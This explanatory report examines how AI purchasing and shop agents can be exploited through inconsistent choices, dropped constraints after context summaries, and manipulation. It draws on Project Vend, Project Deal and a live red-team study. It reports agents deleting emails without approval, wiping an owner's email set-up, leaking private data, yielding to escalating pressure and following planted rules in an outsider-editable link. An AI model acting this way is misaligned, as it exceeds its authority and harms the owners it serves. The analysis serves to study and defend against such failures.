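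These experiments show that separate runs differ, but none included a customer who could move between runs and exploit the differences. The profit in the bathrobe example is therefore still an inference.

In a live test, an outsider exploited an agent's lack of records from another channel, though the outsider also used deception. Twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that had email accounts, files and a chat server (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*). One agent refused a researcher's requests for private information. The researcher then changed their display name to the owner's, but the agent noticed the deception because the researcher's account number had not changed. When the researcher tried again in a new private channel, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. It accepted the false name and followed orders to delete its own memory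 files.

Deception caused much of this loss, since a consistent agent could also have believed the false name. The missing record would matter just as much with an honest wholesaler, who could bring one instance an offer that another had already refused. The look-back rule, which forbids taking anything worse than a refused option, also fails if the scaffold does not pass on the list of refusals.

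### A planner and an executor

Some scaffolds use a planner to decide what to do and an executor to do it. Suppose the planner instructs the executor to keep the hotel on the cheapest contract for 100 sets of linen. The planner uses "cheapest" to mean the lowest total cost, but the executor compares prices per set.

| | Price per set | Delivery | Total for 100 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | $50 | $200 | $5,200 |
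| Contract B | $49 | $400 | $5,300 |

The executor pays a $10 fee to move from A to B. When the planner reviews the result, it orders a move back to A, for another $10. If the executor keeps the original instruction, it may switch to B again the next day. The planner and the executor each rank the contracts consistently, and the wholesaler has described both contracts accurately.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) shows that planners and executors often disagree about the current state of a task. When each reported its understanding of that state, the reports conflicted at least once in 85% of the failed runs analysed, while the executor departed from the plan in 31.1%. Mismatches were more frequent when one model was much more capable than the other. The 85% figure does not show that disagreement caused the failures, because a run can contain a harmless mismatch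 and fail for another reason.

An executor may also understand the plan but not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common design in which the planner's text goes to a general-purpose executor and nothing in the software makes the executor follow it. Both papers concern failed tasks rather than trades. No one has tested whether a wholesaler could collect repeated fees from such a disagreement, which would be possible only if the planner never corrected its instruction.

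### Summaries that drop constraints

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the scaffold usually has a model write a summary and continues from that alone, which researchers call compaction. The instance that continues may therefore follow different rules from the one that started, even though the manager has changed nothing.

Losing an instruction when context is summarized can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction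 after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept 17% of such constraints on average. One model kept around 90% when the session was a tenth as long, which suggests that more frequent summaries of shorter sessions lose less each time. But each further summary is another chance to lose a rule, and a summary of a summary cannot restore a rule that the earlier one left out. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

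Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, where the summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. This is far above the 17% in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' study, but they used different models and scaffolds and hid most of their constraints at the start of long, unrelated conversations. For a business, the kind of information lost in the real sessions is more worrying than the amount. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch.

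The rules that protect a purchasing agent from exploitation are mostly of that second type, such as "never pay more than $50 a set" or "do not pay to change contracts". A wholesaler whose offer was refused could make the same truthful offer again after the agent's next summary. The manager might not notice, because the frequency of summaries hardly affected most agents' scores on their main task. However, Salle and colleagues did not find that lost rules caused cheating, since the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

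A counterparty may be able to cause an inconsistency deliberately. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes attacks in which an outsider influences a summary so that it omits a legitimate constraint. Shapira and colleagues found a related weakness in stored memory. One agent kept a link to rules that an outsider could edit, followed the outsider's changes, and shared the link with another agent. This is prompt injection, not exploitation by inconsistency, but it shows the risk in giving instances a shared record. The record can pass on planted rules as easily as real ones, just as an inherited history can pass on another agent's goal drift.

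### A supervisor with the same blind spots

A principal might have a second instance approve every trade. In Project Vend, covered in the next section, Anthropic similarly had an AI manager supervise an AI shopkeeper. A second instance helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose an agent accepts 10% of bad offers. If its supervisor also misses 10% and their errors are independent, 1% of bad offers get through. If the supervisor misses 60% of the offers that fooled the agent, 6% get through. If the supervisor always agrees with the agent, all 10% get through. A persistent wholesaler also reuses the offers that pass both checks.

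*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often if they shared a developer or underlying architecture, or if both were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Switching to another type of system may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and another kind of automated judge graded work, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

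The tests measured errors in answers and grades, so it is an inference that a supervisor would approve the same exploitative trades. The inference is most plausible for the lasting conflicts that Ford and colleagues found in models' valuations. If a model always overvalues an upgrade when a seller splits it into small steps, another instance shown the same steps will probably overvalue it too.

### When several instances help

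If errors differ, several instances can be much safer than one. Three instances that each misjudge 10% of offers independently will produce a wrong majority in only 2.8% of cases:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

*Who can we trust?* (2026) develops this idea for panels of model judges. It estimates how reliable each judge is on each comparison instead of counting every vote equally, which makes the panel's results more stable.

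The instances can run on the same model if they have different information. In the live test by Shapira and colleagues, one agent recognised that a researcher was manipulating another and warned it, and the two agreed on a safer policy. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but only one had been complying with the researcher's requests. Similarly, an instance that saw only the hotel's holdings before and after the three swaps of linen contracts could notice that the hotel had the same linen and $3 less, without having to rank the contracts.

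## What happened when agents ran shops and handled real requests

In 2025, Anthropic put an agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office and later added a second agent to supervise the first. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The first agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to get things cheaply. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

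### Discounts that came back within days

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first month or so, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it lost money. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become a craze among the staff.

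Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them asked whether this was wise when 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This reversal is the closest the shop came to dynamic inconsistency, because Claudius already knew who its customers were and that they liked discounts. An employee who knew the pattern could have waited a few days and paid $15 for a $20 item without saying anything false. But the cause may have been poor memory. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial problems. Claudius may have restored the discounts because its notes left out the decision to end them.

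Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. On this view, Claudius had two conflicting objectives, making a profit and pleasing the customer. An agent can have both objectives and still choose consistently. If it always valued a customer's happiness at $5, it would give $5 off to anyone who asked, and its owner would lose money because the agent had a steady preference that the owner didn't share. Claudius ended its discounts and then brought them back, which is better evidence of inconsistency than the discounts themselves.

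Some mistakes served neither objective. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States. The sale would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the employee fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

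Anthropic did not run a second shop with an agent that kept to fixed rules about prices and discounts, so no one can say how much of the loss came from changes of mind and how much from generosity or bad judgment.

### A manager that refused discounts and approved refunds

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as this phase went on.

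Several things changed at once. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. As a result, its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts these required procedures among the most effective changes.

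The second agent, called Seymour Cash, was the shop's chief executive. It set sales targets for Claudius and ruled that all financial decisions needed its approval. Anthropic hoped that it would stop Claudius from giving so much away. After it arrived, concessions to customers changed as follows:

| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
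| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager approved roughly eight in nine of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused over 100.

A rule against discounts limits only one way of giving money to a customer. Suppose an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20. A 25% discount reduces the shop's profit from $8 to $3. If the customer instead pays full price, complains, and receives a full refund without returning the item, the shop loses $12. A manager that refuses the discount but approves the refund saves $5 and gives up $20. A customer who is refused a discount can therefore use the same argument to ask for a different concession, such as a refund.

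Whether the shop gained or lost from this shift depends on how common refunds were before. Suppose it gave 100 discounts of $3 and ten refunds of $20 in the month before the manager arrived, at a total cost of $500. If discounts fell by 80% and refunds tripled, the total would rise to $660. If the shop had started with only two refunds, the total would fall from $340 to $180. Anthropic gives the percentage changes but not the starting numbers. It says the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

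These figures don't prove that the manager's choices were inconsistent. A customer whose order never arrives should get a refund, and a shop that sells more will usually pay more refunds. The choices would be inconsistent if the manager would refuse a customer a $5 discount but grant the same customer a $20 refund on the same grounds. Nobody tested such pairs of requests. The fall in discounts is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic had improved the agents' prompts and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

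The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. It also failed to follow its own advice to "execute with discipline". The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer prompts. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink.

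### False claims and missing knowledge

During the first phase, the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without researching them first. Part of this loss came from missing knowledge, since an agent with consistent preferences could have quoted the same prices if it didn't know what the cubes cost. Showing Claudius the purchase price was a sensible remedy for that part. But employees had also goaded it into selling at a loss, and seeing the purchase price does not stop an agent from giving in to pressure.

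The onion contract is a clearer case of missing knowledge. In the second phase, an engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager enthusiastically proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If P is the January price per pound, the shop's gain is

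$$400 \times (0.65 - P)$$

One supplier's prices ranged from $0.50 to $0.80. At the two ends of that range, the shop would have gained or lost $60. The contract was not a Dutch book, because the shop could win, and the terms were balanced if $0.65 was a good forecast. But the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind. Another employee told the agents about the law, and the manager cancelled the plan. A perfectly consistent agent that didn't know about the law might have signed the contract.

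Employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below market value. Anthropic calls this an attempted arbitrage but doesn't report whether anyone succeeded. If the shop bought a bar for $1,000 and sold it for $900, the customer could resell it for $1,000 and keep $100. The agent might make that sale because it had an outdated gold price, but if it could see that the bar had cost $1,000, the sale would conflict with its goal of making a profit. A customer could then order another bar every day, and each order would leave the shop with no gold and $100 less.

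Claudius was also easy to mislead. While organising a vote on a name for the manager, it accepted without evidence one employee's claim that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". This was ordinary deception, since any agent that believed the claim would count the votes. Claudius then made its own mistake by confusing the vote on a name with a vote for chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Anthropic's staff had to restore the manager they had planned.

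In another incident, an employee claimed to have seen people taking items without paying. Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had not considered that this was well below California's minimum wage or that it had no authority to hire anyone. It dropped the idea when another employee pointed out the problems.

Employees eventually lost interest in tricking the shop, so Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), the newspaper's technology columnist Joanna Stern led the trial, and its lesson was not to hire such an agent "unless you want to lose a whole lot of money". Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish and announced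 that everything in the machine was free. The trial ended after three weeks. According to the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, the reporters persuaded the agent to start a kind of socialist revolution, in which it gave away snacks and the PlayStation.

Giving everything away contradicts an instruction to make a profit, but the cause could have been deception or inconsistency. The reporters deceived the agent if they convinced it that its owners wanted free snacks. If they told it nothing false, and it gave away under repeated pressure what it would have charged for in a new session, the loss came from inconsistency. A group of people who spend three weeks trying to break an agent will probably use both deception and repeated pressure, and their success is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would manage it.

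### Andon Labs' later shops

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how the project grew within about a year into stores and cafés run by agents. One is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that it opened on April 10, 2026, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

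Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent, $100,000 and told it to build a profitable business. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on a *New York Times* report, reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after about four months. Luna approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna told them not to worry. When one employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna immediately offered to send it through a payment service where it had no account.

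Like the first shopkeeper, Luna pleased people at the shop's expense, but in Luna's case they were its employees. The size of the loss is poor evidence of how much this leniency cost. If the shop's account pays the rent of $7,500 a month, then $30,000 of the four-month loss, nearly half, has nothing to do with how Luna treats its staff. A new shop run by a person might also lose money in its first four months, and Andon Labs has no such shop to compare with Luna's.

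Luna's leniency also had limits. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna fired an employee in August 2026. The firing conflicts with its earlier decisions only if Luna had excused the same conduct in similar circumstances.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost money even though nobody persuaded its agent, Mona, to be generous. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first months, when it spent about $38,000 and earned $9,000. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also missed the bakery's deadline for bread orders several times, so employees had to buy pastries at a supermarket. Andon Labs later switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which began cutting the excessive orders.

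The suppliers profited from the eggs, but they only delivered what Mona had ordered. The change of model doesn't show how much better GPT-5.5 is at running a café, because GPT-5.5 took over after the business had bought its initial stock and made its early mistakes.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In Project Deal, agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, and agents running on the weaker model agreed to worse prices. The 186 real deals came from a market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The other three markets were only for the study, so their deals were not carried out. In two of them, each employee had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

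Anthropic estimated how the choice of model affected prices by comparing what the same item sold for in different markets, using all 782 deals in the four markets. Sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more per item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. For example, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and settled for $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, attracted several interested buyers and sold it for $65.

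Comparing average prices without adjusting for the item would exaggerate the gap. Opus sold to Haiku at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when it sold to Opus. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of having Haiku as the buyer, and part of it may reflect which items those pairs traded. Anthropic notes that even the adjusted estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

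As with the folding bicycle in the first section, this is a gap in bargaining skill. In a money pump, the seller's agent would have to buy the ruby back for more than it received, or pay fees on a series of trades that ended with the ruby again. A dealer could have bought the ruby from Haiku for $35 and sold it to someone else for $65, but that profit would come from two people valuing a ruby differently. In the earlier bathrobe example, by contrast, both instances traded for the same hotel.

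Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices. Sellers who asked for this received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. Employees' judgments of their results also didn't always match the prices. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

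One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and didn't always produce much detail, so an agent with consistent preferences might easily have done the same. Project Deal did not test whether a determined trader could exploit the agents. The participants were volunteers from one company, Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend, and it did not try to make the market especially competitive.

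### Requests from people other than the owner

Each agent in Project Deal represented one person. In a live test that Shapira and colleagues ran in February 2026, each agent also had an owner, but it received requests from other people too, whose interests could conflict with the owner's. The researchers tried to make the agents fail and reported the results as eleven case studies. Their aim was to find weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. They also gave the agents far more access than the scaffold's makers recommend and let strangers contact the agents directly.

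In one case, an agent called Jarvis managed a fictional owner's mailbox. When a researcher asked for the Social Security number in an email, it refused. When asked for the whole email instead, it gave the text, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. The agent refused a small concession and granted a larger one that contained it, as happened with the discounts and refunds in Anthropic's shop.

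The researcher had also told Jarvis a false story about a project with an urgent deadline, so deception played a part. But the story doesn't easily explain why Jarvis withheld the number but released the email. Whether or not Jarvis believed the researcher was entitled to the owner's data, it could have treated both requests the same way. It must have judged the request by its wording or failed to consider what the email contained.

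Another agent, Ash, promised a researcher that it would keep a fictional password secret. It then revealed that the secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails. After the researcher twice approved what Ash called the "nuclear" option, it wiped its own email set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash had put the researcher's request ahead of its owner's property and still not fulfilled it, because the email remained on the provider's server. Part of the damage came from Ash's mistaken belief that the wipe would delete the email, but a consistent agent that put its owner first would at least have asked him before destroying his set-up.

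Ash was also vulnerable to guilt. It had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained, and Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. Alex rejected this and kept asking for more:

1. Ash showed Alex the full document.
2. It deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its stored memory.
3. It refused to reveal the whole memory file, but offered to show what it had removed.
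4. It offered to delete the entire file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate.
5. It agreed to leave the chat server and began refusing to answer other people.

This partly resembles a money pump, because Ash accepted a series of demands one at a time, and Alex's rejection of each concession led to a larger one. But the demands did not return Ash to where it had started, and the first complaint was justified, so Ash owed Alex some remedy. Alex also incorrectly described deleting everything as the only option. A fair test would present the final demand to a new instance that knew about the privacy violation but had made no earlier concessions. If it refused to leave, the sequence of demands would explain why Ash agreed.

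A wholesaler could use the same approach with a legitimate grievance. Suppose the hotel's agent pays an invoice two days late, and a fair penalty would be $20. The wholesaler rejects an apology, then $20, then $50, and settles only when the agent agrees to pay more for next year's linen. It can do all this without saying anything false. An agent with a fixed view of what it owed for the delay would stop at $20, however disappointed the wholesaler claimed to be.

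Shapira and colleagues suggest that such agents have no reliable representation of whom they serve and what they owe each person, so they tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. Ash had spent over an hour promising to leave when its owner told it that the server belonged to it and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash agreed at once to stay. This reversal may have been reasonable, because an instruction from the owner is new information to an agent that serves him. Ash also had nothing to undo, because it had not yet left. A purchasing agent that had already signed a year's contract could not reverse its concession so easily.

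## Remedies and what they cost

To stop the hotel's agent from trading in a circle among the three linen contracts, a developer can train the model to rank them consistently or add a rule to the scaffold that blocks the third trade whatever the model prefers. Training may help in situations nobody foresaw, but it can fail without anyone noticing. A rule in code is easier to check, but it covers only the trades its author thought of.

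### Penalties that need no right answers

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which usually measures how far the model's answers are from correct or preferred ones. Andrews proposes adding a penalty to the loss for answers that conflict with each other. A developer can calculate this penalty without knowing the right answers, because the probabilities of "on time" and "late" should add up to one no matter when the linen arrives.

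The idea relies on representation theorems. These prove that a set of answers obeys certain rules if and only if some single objective could explain all of them. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers can find that kind of inconsistency. Andrews describes three penalties:

| Answers tested | Penalty | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | L(p), the arbitrage profit | One probability distribution fits them all |
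| Purchases at various prices | 1 − CCEI | One utility function fits them all |
| Bets at various prices | 1 − E | One set of beliefs and one utility function fit them all |

L(p) is the guaranteed profit per unit staked that Andrews and Sarkar measured for 15 models. The CCEI, or critical cost efficiency index, works on shopping choices. Suppose the hotel's agent has $100 to spend in each of two months:

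| | Towel price | Sheet price | Agent buys | Cost of the other month's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $10 | $5 | 8 towels, 4 sheets | $80 |
| April | $5 | $10 | 4 towels, 8 sheets | $80 |

In March the agent passed over April's combination, although it was $20 cheaper. In April it did the reverse. If it always wants more linen, no single ranking explains both purchases. The index measures how much cheaper the rejected option has to be before the conflict disappears:

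$$\text{CCEI} = \sup\{e \in [0,1] : \text{no conflict remains}\}$$

Here x_t is the purchase made at prices p_t, and it counts as preferred to x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e(p_t·x_t). In the example, both preferences stop counting once e falls below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. Andrews points out that the index can miss a conflict when the rejected option costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

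The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a claim that pays $1 if the linen is on time costs 60 cents, and a claim that pays $1 if it is late costs 40 cents. The agent spends $100 on 120 on-time claims and 70 late ones. The prices then swap, and it buys 70 on-time claims and 120 late ones. An agent that does not enjoy risk buys more of the more expensive claim only if it thinks that event is at least one and a half times as likely as the other. It cannot think this of both events, so its purchases conflict. The conflict disappears if one payoff counts as larger than another only when it is still larger after being multiplied by a small enough number e. E is the largest such e. Here E is 70/120, or about 0.58, and the penalty, 1 − E, is about 0.42.

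Andrews has not trained a model with these penalties. In work that Andrews cites, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts, and the arbitrage profit against it fell even though they had not targeted consistency. The shopping penalty may have less to correct, since Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had an average CCEI above 0.997 when it divided a budget between two goods. Harder choices among many goods might reveal more conflicts.

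Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, because it is not clear that different roles should agree. This is sensible for testing a single decision-maker, but it leaves out the conflict between the hotel's finance, logistics and housekeeping instances. Each instance could have a penalty of zero while majority voting among them still produces cyclic preferences.

A penalty of zero also doesn't mean the agent has good preferences, since an agent that always picks the most expensive contract can be perfectly consistent. The test for bets penalises agents that are especially cautious when they don't know the probabilities, although a hotel dealing with an unfamiliar supplier might want that caution.

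### Training against a bettor

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) went further and trained models against an opponent that looks for Dutch books. The paper traces part of the problem to the way models learn from text. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from authors who believe a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 60% when asked in the believers' style and 40% when asked in the deniers' style. A bettor can use the believers' style to sell the model a $1 bet on the claim for 60 cents, use the deniers' style to buy the same bet for 40 cents, and keep the 20-cent difference.

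More text doesn't help, because the model is already predicting its text perfectly. Its training never compares the answers it would give to the same question in two styles. Dragonevskiy's full training objective adds that comparison:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{trader's profit}] + \mu\,(p-t)^2$$

The first term measures errors on the ordinary task. The second is the profit of an imaginary trader, multiplied by a weight λ. The third compares the model's probability p with the truth t, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and μ is its weight. In the first training experiments the trader could make two kinds of bet on a statement φ, with these profits per unit staked:

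$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|p(\varphi) + p(\text{not } \varphi) - 1| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_1(\varphi) - p_2(\varphi)|$$

The first comes from a statement and its negation, and the second from two ways of asking about the same statement.

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured the profit from trading against four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He planned to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, and the medians ranged from 0 to 0.024. Despite these low medians, there were large conflicts between two formats, one asking for "yes" or "no" in Russian and the other for "true" or "false" in English. Trading between them earned an average of 0.15 per unit staked against the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.064 against the 7-billion version. The larger model was almost perfectly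 coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about the heights of mountains and lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy found these patterns after the planned test had failed, and ran new experiments to investigate them.

The training experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the table, "negation profit" is the median profit from betting on statements and their negations, averaged over the training runs. The last column gives accuracy on questions that require a chain of comparisons.

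| Training | Runs | Negation profit | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 55% | 73% |
| Task only | 10 | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Task and trader | 4 | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Task, trader and truth term | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Without the truth term, half of the runs ended in answers that were consistent but useless. Dragonevskiy found two versions of this failure. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 50%. The probabilities of a statement and its negation then add up to one, and both formats agree, so the trader can't profit, but the principal also learns nothing from the answers. In the other, the model gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but no longer reflected the truth.

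The 50% answers satisfy this trader only because it can combine just two bets. If the hotel's agent gave 50% to delivery on Monday, 50% to Tuesday and 50% to "Monday or Tuesday", a wholesaler with three bets could exploit it as before. Extreme answers are harder to catch. An agent that is certain the linen will arrive by Friday can be coherent about every related event and still pay $99 for a bet that pays $100 if it does. A wholesaler who knows the van has broken down would sell it that bet. Training for consistency alone would not prevent this loss, because it comes from a false belief.

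With the truth term, eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. The term may not be the only cause, because the second experiment also lowered λ and kept the best version of the model from each run. A later test separated the trader's effect from the truth term's. On negations, the truth term alone cut the profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the trader cut it to 0.0015. Between the two formats, the truth term alone did not help. The average profit was 0.137, compared with 0.116 after task training only, and adding the trader cut it to 0.041.

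The results on other models were mixed. On Phi-3.5, the trader halved the arbitrage profit between formats without lowering accuracy on facts. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on facts collapsed to 51% in one of four runs. A small follow-up with different weights avoided the collapse in all four runs. Before training, the Qwen model had looked nearly coherent partly because it was close to certain about almost everything, so a low arbitrage profit can hide overconfidence.

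Dragonevskiy also replaced the hand-written trader with a small model that had to find profitable bets itself. Given four real opportunities and four decoys, the model learned to put 75% of its budget on the real ones. This matters because nobody can list every way a wholesaler might word a question.

A less demanding remedy leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities afterwards so that they agree. In Dragonevskiy's test, this raised accuracy on pairs of negations from 53% to 61% but lowered it on pairs of differently worded questions from 50% to 47%. When a model is guessing, making two answers agree can change a right answer to a wrong one as easily as it can correct a wrong one.

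No outside experts have reviewed the paper, and the statements came from a limited set of templates. The trained models never bought or sold anything. GPT-OSS-120B lost heavily to a profit-seeking opponent despite its coherent forecasts, so this kind of training should be tested in real negotiations before a hotel relies on it.

### Limits enforced in code

A scaffold can limit losses without changing the model, for instance by rejecting any linen priced above $50 a set. Such a limit works whatever causes the loss, as does the minimum share of 30 in Wang and colleagues' bargaining game.

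The limit's effectiveness depends on how it is enforced. In Project Vend, the AI manager sent the shopkeeper a message that ruled out "pricing under 50% margin". For an item that cost $12, that means charging at least $24. The shopkeeper could ignore the message, whereas a checkout program could reject every lower price. But a strict minimum can also lose sales. If the item would sell at $20 but not at $24, the shop gives up $8 in profit.

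Spending limits cap the total an agent can spend. If the hotel allows $20 a week in exchange fees, an agent swapping linens in a circle at $1 a swap has to stop after 20 swaps that week. The same limit would also prevent the agent from paying a $25 fee to leave a contract that overcharges the hotel by $500.

In such cases the scaffold can ask a person. Anthropic gave the Project Vend shopkeeper no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. But people who have to approve many actions get tired, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that they may let unsafe actions through.

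The approver also needs to see the combined effect of the trades. A manager who looks at one linen swap at a time sees only a small fee for a contract that the agent prefers. The manager would notice the problem at once if the request showed that the hotel was about to have its original contract back and $3 less. If only trades above $50 needed approval, none of these swaps would reach the manager, so the threshold should apply to the running total.

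### A rule against coming back poorer

Ordinary software can also detect the circle itself. The scaffold records what the agent holds and how much cash it has after every trade. It then refuses any trade that would return the agent to earlier holdings with less cash. If h and c are the holdings and cash after a proposed trade, the scaffold refuses it when

$$h = h_s \ \text{ and } \ c < c_s \quad \text{for some earlier moment } s$$

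The linen circle then goes as follows:

| Offer | Result if accepted | Earlier moment with the same contract | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A and $100 | – | – |
| A for C | C and $99 | None | Allow |
| C for B | B and $98 | None | Allow |
| B for A | A and $97 | A and $100 | Refuse |

The agent keeps contract B and $98. The wholesaler can offer C again, but the agent prefers B. In a circle of any length, the agent pays only to swap to a contract it has not held before, so with ten contracts and a $1 fee it can lose at most $9.

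The rule also blocks the money pump with the upfront payment, in which a foresighted agent pays $1 to keep contract A. Paying would leave the agent with A and $99, which is worse than the A and $100 it already had.

The rule leaves the agent's preferences inconsistent. The agent still prefers A to B and would accept the third trade if the rule allowed it. It has lost $2 and may not hold the contract that is best for the hotel. A stored ranking of the contracts would protect it better, provided someone can write a good one.

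Applied literally, the rule would also stop ordinary purchases. A hotel that buys ten boxes of soap, uses them and buys ten more has the same soap as before and less cash. The scaffold should ignore goods that the hotel has used up and apply the rule only to exchanges. It also needs an exception for new information. If the agent has switched an order to economy delivery and a wedding party then decides to arrive earlier, paying to switch back is sensible. The manager could approve that trade individually, which takes time but leaves the rule in force for everything else.

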